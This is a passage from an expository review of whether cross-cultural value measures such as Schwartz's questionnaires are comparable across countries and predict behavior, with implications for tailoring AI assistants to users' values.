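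The circle clearly failed to appear in two clusters, one made up mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey and the other a mixture that included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa. In both, the values formed two blocks instead, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. Universalism and security, which lie far apart on the circle, were in the same block. A system that relied on the circle would wrongly predict that people in these clusters who care a great deal about security care less about universalism.

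Culture alone does not explain these results. Other Eastern European samples were in a cluster whose values were nearly in the predicted order, and a cluster in which all ten values tended to rise and fall together drew heavily on data from Schwartz's older questionnaire. Steinmetz and colleagues also had to assume that the questionnaires measured each value the same way everywhere, which is what invariance tests check.

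Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, examined the missing dimension, which contrasts growth values, such as universalism and self-direction, with protective ones, such as security and power. In 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, the dimension's share of the variance in answers ranged from 22 percent in Austria to 2 percent in Turkey, and this share correlated at .76 with a country's level of development. But where the dimension was weak, people were also more inclined to agree with every item, so the flattening of the circle may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires.

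Schwartz and Cieciuch found an acceptable circle in Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine, where Strack and Dobewall found almost no sign of this dimension. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Schwartz and Cieciuch used 57 items instead of 21, and their sample in each country had fewer than 250 people, with an average age of about 24. Their method was also more lenient. They centered the answers, which Strack and Dobewall warn creates artificial opposition between values, and they used a mapping technique that tends to produce circles, according to research cited by Steinmetz and colleagues. The evidence that opposing values conflict is therefore strong for Western Europe and for young people who fill in the long questionnaire, but much weaker for the general population of poorer countries.

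### Approximate invariance

The usual tests require loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across groups, although a tiny difference between two countries would hardly affect their scores. To test for approximate invariance, researchers instead assume that the differences between groups average zero and have a small variance, then check whether the data are compatible with that assumption. Partial invariance requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal for some items and places no limit on how much they differ for the others.

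Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, applied this approach to an earlier version of the PVQ-RR in eight countries, six of them in the European Union or Switzerland. An exact test had found scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values, and the approximate test found it for all nineteen. For most values, the researchers set the variance of the differences at 0.01, so about 95 percent of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The one-point shift in country B would be far outside that range.

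Stimulation, achievement and humility failed the test at first and passed only after Cieciuch and colleagues doubled the permitted variance. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much variance is too much to permit. Some individual items also differed by more than the assumption allowed, as the item about being creative did in Finland and Poland. The result suggests that intercepts often differ only slightly between these countries, but it comes from convenience samples of similar societies.

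The approach was less successful with the PVQ-21. In *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018) analyzed responses from 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed the test in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation passed in only some countries. In the 49-group study, however, self-enhancement did worst. A developer therefore cannot choose a fixed set of values that are always safe to compare.

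Scores that are not fully comparable may still be good enough to rank countries roughly. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) used the European Social Survey's questions about trust, answered by 546,954 people in 39 countries, to compare simple country averages with scores adjusted for differences in loadings and intercepts. Within each round of the survey, the two correlated at .98 or higher, although the simple averages made differences between countries look more certain than they were. This result may not hold for values, which are harder to measure than trust. The trust scales, with three questions each, had reliabilities above .75, far higher than the PVQ-21's average.

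Bratt also shows that passing a test does not prove that scores are comparable. If people in one country exaggerate their answers to every benevolence item by the same amount, the model gives the same result as it would if they really were more benevolent. The tests miss this bias because they only detect items that behave differently from the other items for the same value.

### Emancipative values and moral foundations

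Some researchers reject the requirement of invariance altogether. Their dispute with those who defend it is mostly about the index of emancipative values, which political scientists use to explain differences between countries, including how democratic they are. The political scientist Christian Welzel built the index from World Values Survey questions about independence, gender equality, political voice, and the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

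In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods questioned whether value measures from the World Values Survey could be compared between countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the index lacked invariance across countries and cultural zones and mixed several kinds of values that relate differently to democracy. One part of the index, which Sokolov calls pro-choice values, passed a test of approximate invariance.

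Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, replied that such failures result largely from arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 6, the variance of a group's answers cannot exceed (6 − mean) × (mean − 1). This limit is 6.25 when the group's mean is 3.5, but only 0.96 when it is 5.8. When nearly everyone in a country gives the top answer, answers to different items cannot vary together much. The estimated loadings can then differ from those of other countries even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, found that differences in how much answers vary within countries accounted for most of the apparent problems with questions about sexual emancipation.

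Welzel and colleagues would judge a measure by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that this test already assumes comparable scores. If people in democracies agree with the items more readily for some unrelated reason, the measure will correlate with democracy even though its scores are not comparable. They add that when answers cluster at the end of a scale, researchers can use models designed for ordered answer categories.

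The two sides also disagree about what the index is. Meuleman and colleagues treat the answers as effects of an underlying value, so the answers should correlate, while Welzel and colleagues treat the index as a sum of parts that need not correlate. Bratt compares this second view to a measure of alcohol consumption, which adds up beer and wine whether or not the same people drink both. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defend the arithmetic argument and offer a mathematical proof of it. The dispute has since spread to psychology, where *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research.

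Welzel's arguments do little to justify comparing Schwartz scores across cultures. Schwartz defines a value as a goal that lies behind a person's answers, so his scores are not simply sums of unrelated parts. The arithmetic argument mainly accounts for unequal loadings, which are mostly not the problem with Schwartz's questionnaires. Welzel and his colleagues also defend the index as a measure of countries. A country's average can be informative even if the items fit together poorly among individuals, but an AI system that adapts to one user needs a measure that works for individuals.

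The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is no better suited to comparing cultures. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested a short version in 27 countries in 2020 and found that its five-part structure did not fit the data well, so it failed at the configural level. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, developed with many non-Western samples, that splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

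### What a global target could compare

A company that runs one assistant worldwide might survey its users and give the assistant a different default profile in each country. In almost any country, it could defend a default that ranks benevolence well above power. It could also ask whether users who value tradition more than their compatriots want different advice, and whether that difference is larger in Turkey than in Sweden. Metric invariance is enough for both questions because they concern how values relate to other variables, although the strength of those relationships may vary between cultures.

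If one country's average on tradition is 0.3 points higher, the company could not safely make the assistant more traditional there, because unequal intercepts could produce the whole difference. Averaging national profiles into a single worldwide target has a similar weakness, because it would give more weight to values whose items people in large countries happen to agree with readily. The company could adjust for this where it has found partial or approximate invariance, as Davidov and colleagues did for Denmark and Spain, but that becomes harder with each country it adds.

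Profiles of individual users have the same problem, though less obviously. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's advice system compares one user's security score with the same user's benevolence score. It never compares people in different countries, but a shifted intercept can still change which of the two scores is higher. A developer could remove the effect of unequal intercepts by subtracting the national average from each answer. The profile would then show only how a user differs from others in their country, and the system would need another source for the priorities they share.

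Two users with equal scores for security could still need different advice, because security may mean savings in one country and close family ties in another. Adjusting loadings or intercepts would not reveal that difference.

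## How strongly values correlate with behavior

The third claim behind construct-level targets is that value priorities predict behavior. Researchers have published many correlations between the two, and their size depends heavily on what was counted as behavior. For example, a researcher could compare the accountant's security score with her opinion of start-ups, her own account of how much she saves, her husband's account, or her bank records. Most of the evidence consists of opinions and self-reports, which are the easiest to collect.

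### Attitudes

A 2013 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer related values only to attitudes. It covered 91 samples and 30,357 people in 31 countries. According to a summary by Victoria University of Wellington, *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, attitudes about care and fairness are related to the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and political and religious attitudes to the contrast between openness to change and conservation. Attitudes toward one's own group depend on the national context as much as on personal values.

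*The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, by Feldman, Chao and colleagues, reports three studies of unethical conduct with 107,087 people in total, but 99 percent of them took part only in the first study, which measured attitudes rather than behavior. Most were respondents to two large international surveys who had judged how wrong or justifiable it is to exaggerate an insurance claim, dodge a fare or cheat on taxes. Tolerance of such conduct correlated at .31 with self-enhancement, .20 with openness to change, −.25 with self-transcendence and −.26 with conservation. These figures are corrected for noise in the questionnaires, which makes the correlations stronger.

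Attitudes matter to AI developers because much of what a chatbot produces is opinion and advice, and whether a user agrees with it is an attitude. But people often agree with something and then do little about it. In *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, Carrus, Tiberio and colleagues (2021) pooled 102 samples and found that favorable attitudes correlated at .57 with the intention to save energy but only at .31 with the saving people reported. Where researchers had measured actual behavior, the correlation was .34, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from −.10 to .67). This estimate is no lower than the one for self-reports, and the data are too sparse to show whether attitudes predict actual energy use less well.

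### Everyday behavior, as people report it

Carrus and colleagues found an average correlation of .27 between pro-environmental values and saving energy, based on seven samples with 5,711 people. The individual correlations ranged from .06 to .37. The average mixes behavior with intentions, since some studies asked only what people planned to do. Across all the studies that measured both, intentions correlated with behavior at .30. In the pessimistic case where values correlate at .27 with intentions and affect energy use only through them, their correlation with energy use would be .27 × .30, or about .08. Carrus and colleagues found no significant difference between studies of intentions and studies of behavior, but seven samples are too few to reliably detect one.

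These values are also more directly related to the behavior than any in a standard profile. Calling environmental protection a guiding principle is a better indicator of how someone heats their home than a high score on universalism, because universalism also covers equality and tolerance.

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003), the classic comparison of all ten values, related each value to common, recurrent behaviors that express it. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to their matching behaviors. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The behaviors also related to one another in much the same circular pattern as the values, which would be unlikely if the links were accidental.

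Benevolence and security, which are weakly linked to behavior, were the most important values overall in the large Australian panel. A system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, which emphasizes a user's leading values, would therefore rely on weak predictors for many of its users. It would have better grounds for predicting the behavior of the less typical users who most value tradition or excitement.

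Evidence on helping and harming others covers far more countries. In *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues analyzed four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. They grouped values, traits and motives into two broad orientations. The other-focused orientation includes self-transcendence and conservation values and traits such as compassion. The self-focused orientation includes self-enhancement and openness-to-change values and traits such as assertiveness.

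More other-focused people generally reported more helpful and less harmful behavior, and this result was highly consistent across countries. More self-focused people tended to report more helpful and more harmful behavior, though the link with helping varied substantially between countries and between measures. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group wants from an act. Helping a neighbor directly achieves what someone who cares about others wants, but for someone who wants status, helping and theft are both means that may or may not work. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, another meta-analysis, also found that the motives behind prosocial and antisocial behavior overlap only partly.

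The consistency across countries is somewhat encouraging for developers, because a high score on caring for others correlates with behavior in the same direction in nearly every country. A high score on power is harder to use, since it may go with more volunteering, more stealing or both. However, the study's size does not improve the quality of its measures. In the first dataset, 1,319 young Americans rated themselves on traits such as being affectionate and independent, then reported whether they had volunteered, given blood, registered as organ donors, stolen things or damaged property. This part of the evidence therefore covers traits close to values and self-reported behavior.

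Having someone else rate a person's behavior avoids relying on that person to report both their values and their behavior. In a 2017 study in four countries, Schwartz and colleagues used partners' ratings of behavior to examine how values that favor an act trade off against values that oppose it. However, partners see little of what someone does at work, and they may infer behavior from talk. For example, they may rate a man who often speaks of his respect for tradition as keeping traditions that he neglects.

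### Observed choices

In their second study, Feldman and colleagues recruited 135 Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them ten cents each to complete a short survey that included the PVQ-21. They then told the workers that the European Union had funded the research and that EU residents would get a two-cent bonus. They also said they could not check where anyone lived, although they recorded locations. Because the workers were in India, any who claimed to live in the EU were lying to get the bonus.

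Lying correlated at .20 with self-enhancement and at −.20 with conservation. With 135 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the self-enhancement correlation runs from about .03 to .36, so the true correlation could be trivial or as strong as any in the first study. Self-transcendence had no significant link to lying. Feldman and colleagues had expected it to matter less here because the lie hurt nobody in particular. They had not expected openness to change to matter, but it was associated with less lying in a regression that included other values. After seeing this result, they suggested that people who like a challenge see no point in cheating at it.

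The third study used the Facebook posts of 1,024 people who had completed a values questionnaire. Software counted features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as few first-person pronouns and many negative emotion words, and combined them into an index of probable dishonesty. The index correlated at .10 with self-enhancement, .08 with openness to change, −.07 with self-transcendence and −.09 with conservation. These tiny correlations are weak evidence of how well values predict honesty, because the index is crude. In the research that produced it, the method distinguished lies from truths with at most 67 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

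People who scored higher on openness to change were less dishonest in the experiment but more dishonest on Facebook. Feldman and colleagues offer a reason for each result, for instance that people who value excitement may exaggerate how exciting their lives are. A developer who had only the users' scores could not have predicted whether higher openness would go with more or less dishonesty.

Economists and psychologists also observe behavior in games where people divide money or choose whether to cooperate. In *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, Heilman and Kusev (2020) gave 63 Romanian adults the PVQ-RR and then a series of choices, each among nine ways to split a sum with another person. Self-transcendence correlated at .26 with generosity, and the other three broad groups of values had no significant correlation with it. The money was hypothetical, so generosity cost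 nothing. Participants had also just described their values, which may have prompted them to choose consistently.

The small sample is a further reason for doubt. With 63 people, a correlation has to reach about .25 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect a weak link only by overestimating it. The much larger body of research on personality traits suggests a plausible upper limit. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of six economic games and found average correlations between −.18 and .26 for 51 traits. If values resemble traits, a typical value would correlate with behavior in such games much less strongly than Heilman and Kusev report.

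### Why two self-reports agree too well

When people report both their values and their behavior, part of the correlation comes from how they answer questions. Someone who likes to appear kind will overstate both how much they care about others and how often they help. Centering does not solve this, because a wish to look kind raises benevolence scores in particular.

A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that benevolence and helping have a true correlation of .20. In each questionnaire, real differences between people account for 60 percent of the variance, a shared tendency toward self-flattery for 15 percent and random noise for the rest. If self-flattery is unrelated to people's real values and conduct, the observed correlation is:

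0.60 × .20 + 0.15 = .27

More than half of that figure reflects self-flattery. If an observer rated the behavior instead, and the ratings contained the same 60 percent of real information but different errors, the correlation would be 0.60 × .20, or .12. The link would then appear more than twice as strong in the self-report study as in the observer study, although both covered the same people.

Some portraits in the PVQ describe behavior as well as values, such as a person who looks for adventure and takes risks, or one who helps those around them. When researchers ask how often respondents take risks or help people, they are partly repeating the same question. A high correlation in such a case shows that people answer consistently, but advocates of value profiles need evidence that the profiles predict behavior.

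One comparison fits this account but does not prove it. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 271 students completed the PVQ-RR and a task in which they divided points between themselves and someone else. Self-transcendence scores were the best predictor of self-reported helpful behavior, while the division of points, unexpectedly, did not predict it. Answers to one questionnaire thus predicted answers to another better than choices in the task did. The researchers suggest instead that the task may measure a preference for equal outcomes rather than a willingness to help, because it never let people give the other person more than they kept. The paper also reports a positive correlation between helping and the wish to dominate others, which may reflect the status that helping brings.

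Shared answering habits can also hide a correlation between values and behavior. If people who care about success understate both their ambition and their generosity to appear modest, their answers may obscure how the two relate. For socially approved values and behaviors, though, these habits are more likely to inflate the correlation, most clearly for benevolence.

### Correcting for noise

Random noise in either measure lowers the observed correlation between values and behavior. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

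Feldman and colleagues corrected the correlation for attitudes in this way, but not those for lying and Facebook posts. The drop from .31 for attitudes to .20 for lying and .10 for Facebook posts therefore exaggerates the difference between attitudes and behavior. If the values and attitude scales had reliabilities of .70 and .80, for example, a corrected correlation of .31 would correspond to an observed one of about .23. That is close to the .20 for lying and well inside its confidence interval, so the studies do not show that self-enhancement predicts cheating less well than it predicts tolerance of cheating.

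For a single act, the correction requires an estimate of how reliable the lying measure was, which nobody has. To get one, researchers would have to tempt the same workers again under the same conditions and see whether the same ones lied. If the self-enhancement score had a reliability of .70, the corrected correlation would be .31 if the lying measure's reliability were .60, and .44 if it were .30. Both figures would describe how values relate to a general tendency to lie for small sums, but they wouldn't help anyone predict whether a particular worker will lie on a particular day.

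Cronbach's alpha can also underestimate or overestimate reliability. It can be too low for the PVQ-21, whose few items deliberately cover different sides of a value, and dividing by too low an estimate makes the corrected correlation too high. Alpha can also be too high because it doesn't account for the temporary fluctuation seen in the Dutch panel.

The correction can also magnify shared bias. People who flatter themselves tend to do so consistently, so the bias looks like reliable measurement. In the example with benevolence and helping, both questionnaires would appear to have a reliability of .75, and correcting the observed .27 would give .36, nearly twice the true correlation. Correcting the observer study would give about .18, close to the true correlation, if the observer's errors were random. A corrected correlation is much more trustworthy when the two measures come from different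 people or different methods. Many of the high correlations in this field come from two questionnaires filled in by the same person.

### Social pressure and strong convictions

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that benevolence, security, conformity and achievement predict behavior poorly because of social pressure. Nearly everyone helps a colleague who asks, stops at red lights and tries to do passable work, whatever they value, so these acts reveal little about a person's values. On this account, the values still motivate people, but norms lead people without those values to behave the same way.

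The account is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without any pressure. If nearly everyone ranks benevolence high, scores on it vary little and so cannot predict much. For example, if benevolence scores were spread 40 percent less widely than stimulation scores, a correlation that would otherwise be .40 would shrink to about .25. Carrus and colleagues similarly speculate that pro-environmental values are now so widely shared that they hardly explain differences in behavior.

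Poor measurement may also explain why some values correlate weakly with behavior. In the 49-group study of the PVQ-RR, achievement and personal security were among the four values that most often failed the reliability test, while stimulation and tradition passed in nearly every group. The comparison is indirect because Bardi and Schwartz did their research long before that questionnaire existed. Poor measurement also doesn't explain the results for benevolence and conformity, which passed in most groups.

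If pressure hides the influence of values, values should predict behavior better where pressure is low. Feldman and colleagues tempted workers who believed that nobody could catch them, and conservation, which includes conformity, still correlated with lying at only −.20. But this was one small act with two cents at stake, so it hardly settles the matter. This matters for AI because people often consult chatbots in private. If Bardi and Schwartz are right, users' values may show more clearly in those requests than in public conduct, and correlations with everyday behavior would understate how useful a profile of those values is to an assistant.

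The correlation between a value and behavior also depends on how strongly people hold the value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, used quantile correlations, which estimate the strength of a link at different points in the distribution instead of averaging over everyone. In a large and varied sample, the link between a value and self-reported everyday behavior was weak among people who cared little about the value and stronger among those who considered it more important.

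The pattern also appeared for behavior constrained by circumstances, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. This is some evidence against the idea that outside constraints erase the influence of values, but money is the main constraint on such spending, while Bardi and Schwartz were concerned with norms.

A developer could use this result to decide which parts of a profile to trust. The links between values and behavior should be strongest for the leading values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system promotes. The result suggests more caution about the low-rated values that the system also lists for the model. For example, Ana's power score of −1.5 may not predict well exactly how she would behave if a promotion came up.

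Better measurement could explain part of the effect. Lake and colleagues found that most values are also more stable in people who hold them strongly, and less noisy scores tend to correlate more strongly with other measures. The reason for the effect hardly matters for predicting behavior from scores, but it does matter for the larger claim that values influence behavior more in people who are committed to them. This is a particular concern because Lee and colleagues relied on self-reports. People with firm convictions may behave more consistently, or they may have a more consistent picture of themselves.

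### What a correlation means for one user

Explained variance makes the correlations above look very small, since one of .20 explains 4 percent. The odds of a correct prediction are easier to apply to an individual. If a value and a behavior both follow normal distributions and have a linear relationship, the probability that a person above the median on the value is also above the median on the behavior is:

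probability = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With no correlation, the probability is 50 percent. The same formula gives the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher value score also scores higher on the behavior. The table's last column is for someone two standard deviations above the mean, who values the goal more than about 98 percent of people do.

| Correlation | A result of about this size | Chance of above-median behavior, for anyone above the median on the value | The same, for someone two standard deviations above the mean |
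|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | Self-enhancement and dishonest-sounding Facebook posts | 53% | 58% |
| .20 | Self-enhancement and lying for two cents | 56% | 66% |
| .27 | Pro-environmental values and saving energy, intentions included | 59% | 71% |
| .50 | Attitudes and saving energy, intentions included | 67% | 88% |

Lying in the experiment was a yes-or-no choice, so the percentages in that row only illustrate how strong the link between values and behavior is. If Lee and colleagues are right, the figures in the last column are somewhat too low for many values, because the link should be stronger at the top of the scale than the average correlation implies.

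At a correlation of .20, knowing whether someone is above or below the median on a value predicts their behavior only slightly better than a coin toss. Of 1,000 users above the median on the value, about 564 would be above the median on the behavior, compared with 436 of 1,000 users below it. That difference might be useful to a company choosing which features to offer a large group of users, but an assistant that relied on the prediction for individual users would be wrong 44 percent of the time.

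A person's whole value profile should predict behavior better than a single score. In the cheating experiment, self-enhancement and conservation each correlated with lying at .20, in opposite directions. If the two were independent, combining them would raise the correlation to about .28 and the chance of a correct prediction from 56 to 59 percent. But the broad groups of values overlap, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Weighting the scores would also require data on the behavior in question, which a developer often lacks.

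These correlations all compare people with one another, whereas an advice system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's compares a single user's values with each other. Ana's centered score for benevolence was +1.5, the highest of the three in her example. If the average person scored +1.7, she would care about benevolence slightly less than average. A positive correlation between benevolence and helping would then imply that she also helps slightly less than average, even though the system would treat benevolence as her top value. To test the system's assumption that people act on the values they rank higher, researchers would have to give people choices between two of their values, such as a promotion that means leaving colleagues behind, and count how often they choose the option that serves the higher-ranked value.

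## Why values predict single acts and new situations less well

A person who values helping others does not help on every occasion, and a questionnaire score contains no information about the occasion. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) uses a model by the psychologist James Rest to divide the path from value to behavior into four stages. The person has to notice that the value is at stake (awareness), decide which act it favors (judgment), resolve to do it (intention) and carry it out (action).

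### From caring to helping

Ana's highest score in the earlier example was for benevolence. Suppose one of her colleagues misses deadlines because he spends his nights looking after his sick mother. Ana may not know about his mother and may think he is careless. If she does know, she may assume that their manager is dealing with it, or feel that he is to blame for taking on too much. In each case her concern for others doesn't affect what she does, however high her score.

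A person who sees that a colleague needs help still has to judge what kind. She could quietly finish his work or tell the manager so that he gets time off, and two people who care equally might choose differently. She also has to weigh caring against other values, such as fairness to the colleagues who would have to take on his share, and which value matters more depends on the case. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty. He would probably refuse to issue a friend a permit without the proper procedure. But if the friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save his friend rather than toss a coin.

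Ana may also conclude that she ought to help but still not intend to, because she is in a hurry, wants a promotion or expects her coworkers to disapprove. If she does plan to speak to her colleague on Friday, he may be away and she may let the matter drop. If her concern carried through each of the four stages 70 percent of the time, it would affect what she did only about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

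Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that in real decisions the stages overlap and can occur in reverse order. Someone who has already decided not to help may conclude afterward that the colleague did not deserve it. The model is also flexible enough to explain almost any weak correlation after the fact. But it does make one testable prediction, which is that questions about a value in a particular context should predict behavior there better than general questions do, because they show whether the person thinks the value applies in that context.

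### General and specific values in three Dutch studies

Van den Berg and colleagues tested this with self-reports from the Netherlands, using moral questionnaires instead of Schwartz's. In two studies, members of a large survey panel rated how much care and fairness matter to them when they judge right and wrong. In the other study, a convenience sample of mostly young, highly educated people answered questions in May 2020 about group loyalty, reciprocity, deference to authority and fairness, and reported how well they had followed the government's COVID-19 rules. The table shows how much of the variation in behavior these general values explained beyond age, gender and education.

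| Behavior | People | General values | Variance they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care given per week | 2,320 | Care and fairness | 0.1% |
| Following hygiene rules | 1,396 | Loyalty, reciprocity, deference, fairness | 1.8% |
| Not visiting vulnerable people | 1,396 | The same four | 1.3% |
| Keeping a distance from others | 1,396 | The same four | 2.7% |
| Days on which they ate chicken | 2,379 | Care and fairness | 0.0% |
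| Eating meat substitutes | 2,379 | Care and fairness | 0.5% |

Care and fairness also did not predict who volunteered for humanitarian, environmental or religious organizations. Fairness was the best predictor of compliance with the COVID-19 rules. People one standard deviation higher on fairness scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on keeping a distance, other things being equal (standardized beta = 0.15). Deference to authority did not significantly predict compliance with any of the three kinds of rule, although the government had issued them all.

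Poor measurement may account for some of the weak results on COVID-19, because the four scales had reliabilities of only .49 to .61. Van den Berg and colleagues got similar results when they entered the twelve questions separately, but single questions are even noisier, so this does little to rule out poor measurement. Noise is a less likely explanation in the other two studies, where the scale for care and fairness had a reliability of .88.

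Panel members in the meat study also rated six statements about animals, for example that society has a moral obligation to promote animal welfare. These animal-specific values predicted eating meat substitutes with a beta of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for general care and fairness. Adding them to the model increased the explained variance by 4.7 percent, and the general values were no longer significant predictors. General concern for others seems to affect this choice only to the extent that people extend it to animals.

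Even the specific values predicted eating chicken only weakly (beta = −0.07). Van den Berg and colleagues point out that eating chicken is a poor measure of avoiding meat, because people who eat less chicken may eat more beef. Some of the statements about animals, such as one about feeling a strong emotional bond with them, are also closer to attitudes than to values. The result may therefore partly repeat the finding that attitudes predict behavior better than values do.

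Schwartz's questionnaires might do somewhat better than these. People can rate every moral concern as extremely relevant, so it is hard to tell from their scores which concern they would put first in a conflict. Centered PVQ scores at least show relative priorities. But those priorities are just as general, and a high benevolence score does not show whether a person thinks of chickens, or of a struggling colleague, as someone to care for.

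### What people count as an example of a value

A value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that a person regards as an example of an abstract value. The social psychologist Gregory Maio has argued that people store values at several levels of abstraction and that some examples come to mind more readily than others. In experiments by Maio and others, people thought about discrimination against either one gender or left-handed people. People judged both kinds of discrimination equally unfair, but those who thought about gender, a typical example of inequality, acted more in line with equality afterward.

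Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. About 30 people per country answered for each of the 23 values. The researchers expected countries to differ but found that even people within the same country disagreed widely. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came from at least half of the people asked about that value. These included putting trash in the bin for protecting the environment (Brazil) and making art for creativity (United Kingdom). No example was that common in India, though many of the Indian answers, written in English, were hard to interpret.

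In a second study, 677 Brazilian and British students tried to match such examples to the values behind them. The British students reliably chose the intended value for 110 of 137 examples, and the Brazilian students did so for 94 of 138. People therefore recognize many more examples of a value than they think of on their own. Someone who cares about the environment may sort their trash but never think of the environment when booking a flight. An assistant that pointed out the connection might change the choice it was supposed to predict.

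The two countries did differ on some examples. Most Britons, for instance, saw not following the crowd as an expression of freedom, while most Brazilians saw it as self-discipline, which belongs to conformity in Schwartz's theory. A profile that ranked freedom above self-discipline would therefore suggest opposite conclusions about the same behavior in Britain and Brazil.

Whether a value draws someone toward an act or away from it can depend on a single belief about the act. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, call this a value-instantiating belief. Someone who values nature will like electric cars if they think the cars help the environment and dislike them if they think the cars harm it. To test the idea, the researchers gave the PVQ-RR to 1,724 people, mostly Americans, and then described three choices. Each participant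 read one description of each choice, which made it seem to serve a certain value, made it seem to harm that value, or was neutral.

The table shows how much people's intention to go ahead, on a seven-point scale, rose or fell with each additional point on the value.

| Choice | Value | Seems to serve the value | Neutral | Seems to harm the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring an immigrant for an IT job | Universalism (concern) | +0.52 | +0.32 | −0.39 |
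| Sharing a ride with a stranger | Security (personal) | +0.03 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Taking a training course | Conformity (rules) | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

In the hiring scenario, the favorable version mentioned that the applicant had suffered discrimination, and the unfavorable version mentioned that he had been accused of sexual harassment. People who scored higher on universalism, which includes caring about justice for everyone, were more willing to hire him in the first version and less willing in the second. A developer who knew only their universalism scores could not have predicted whether higher scorers would be more or less willing to hire him.

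An obvious objection is that the versions described different acts, since riding with a careful driver differs from riding with one who seems to have come from a party. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that people in real life also form their views of the same thing from different information, as readers of left-wing and populist media do about migrants. That is a fair defense of the main finding, but an experiment that gives people different facts cannot show how much their beliefs differ when the facts are the same. The varied examples that Hanel and colleagues collected suggest that those beliefs differ a lot.

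This affects systems like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, in which a language model labels how relevant each value is to a request. The labels don't specify which option serves a value, so the model has to judge that itself. For example, if a user puts personal security first and believes that vaccines are dangerous, a model told to prioritize security would probably recommend vaccination, while the user's concern for security gives them a reason to refuse it. The recommendation may well be better advice, but it poorly predicts what the user will choose.

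Value surveys miss other influences besides beliefs about acts. In *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, Sagiv and Roccas (2021) group the links between values and behavior under three principles: accessibility, interpretation and control. Accessibility is whether a value is active in someone's mind. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* notes that a film can bring pleasure to mind even for a person who does not care much about pleasure. Interpretation is what people take a situation or an act to mean, as in the experiment on hiring and ride sharing. Control is how far people can direct what they do, which a lack of money or time may limit. A survey score measures how important a value is to someone in general, so a system would need other information to tell whether the person will think of the value, what they will take it to require and whether they will be free to act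 on it.

### Acts recorded as they happened

Asking people what matters to them at the moment they act avoids some of these gaps. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) used a phone app to prompt 374 people in Poland, most of them young women, seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past fifteen minutes, said whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important nine of Schwartz's values had been to them while they did it. This produced usable reports of 9,416 freely chosen acts.

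Skimina and colleagues then picked out the acts for which people had rated a value unusually high and sorted them into categories. A few categories mostly expressed one value. When people rated a value that high for watching television, it was hedonism about half the time. But in 14 of the 17 most common categories, at least two values came up often. People linked work to both achievement (outdoing others) and conformity (meeting others' expectations), which are opposing values. If some people work long hours to excel and others because their boss expects it, hours worked may correlate with neither value, even though values influence everyone's choice.

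The study related people's acts to how important values were to them in the moment, not to their general priorities, so it does not show that survey scores predict what people do from hour to hour. Importance in the moment can differ from general priorities. Howes and Gifford mailed 276 residents a scenario about an environmental conflict and found that their judgments of how important a value was varied with the situation (*Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, 2009). Participants in the app study may also think of a value only when the app prompts them, and some read the questions in unintended ways. Skimina and colleagues meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to capture a desire for wealth and power, but participants often rated it very important while eating or sleeping.

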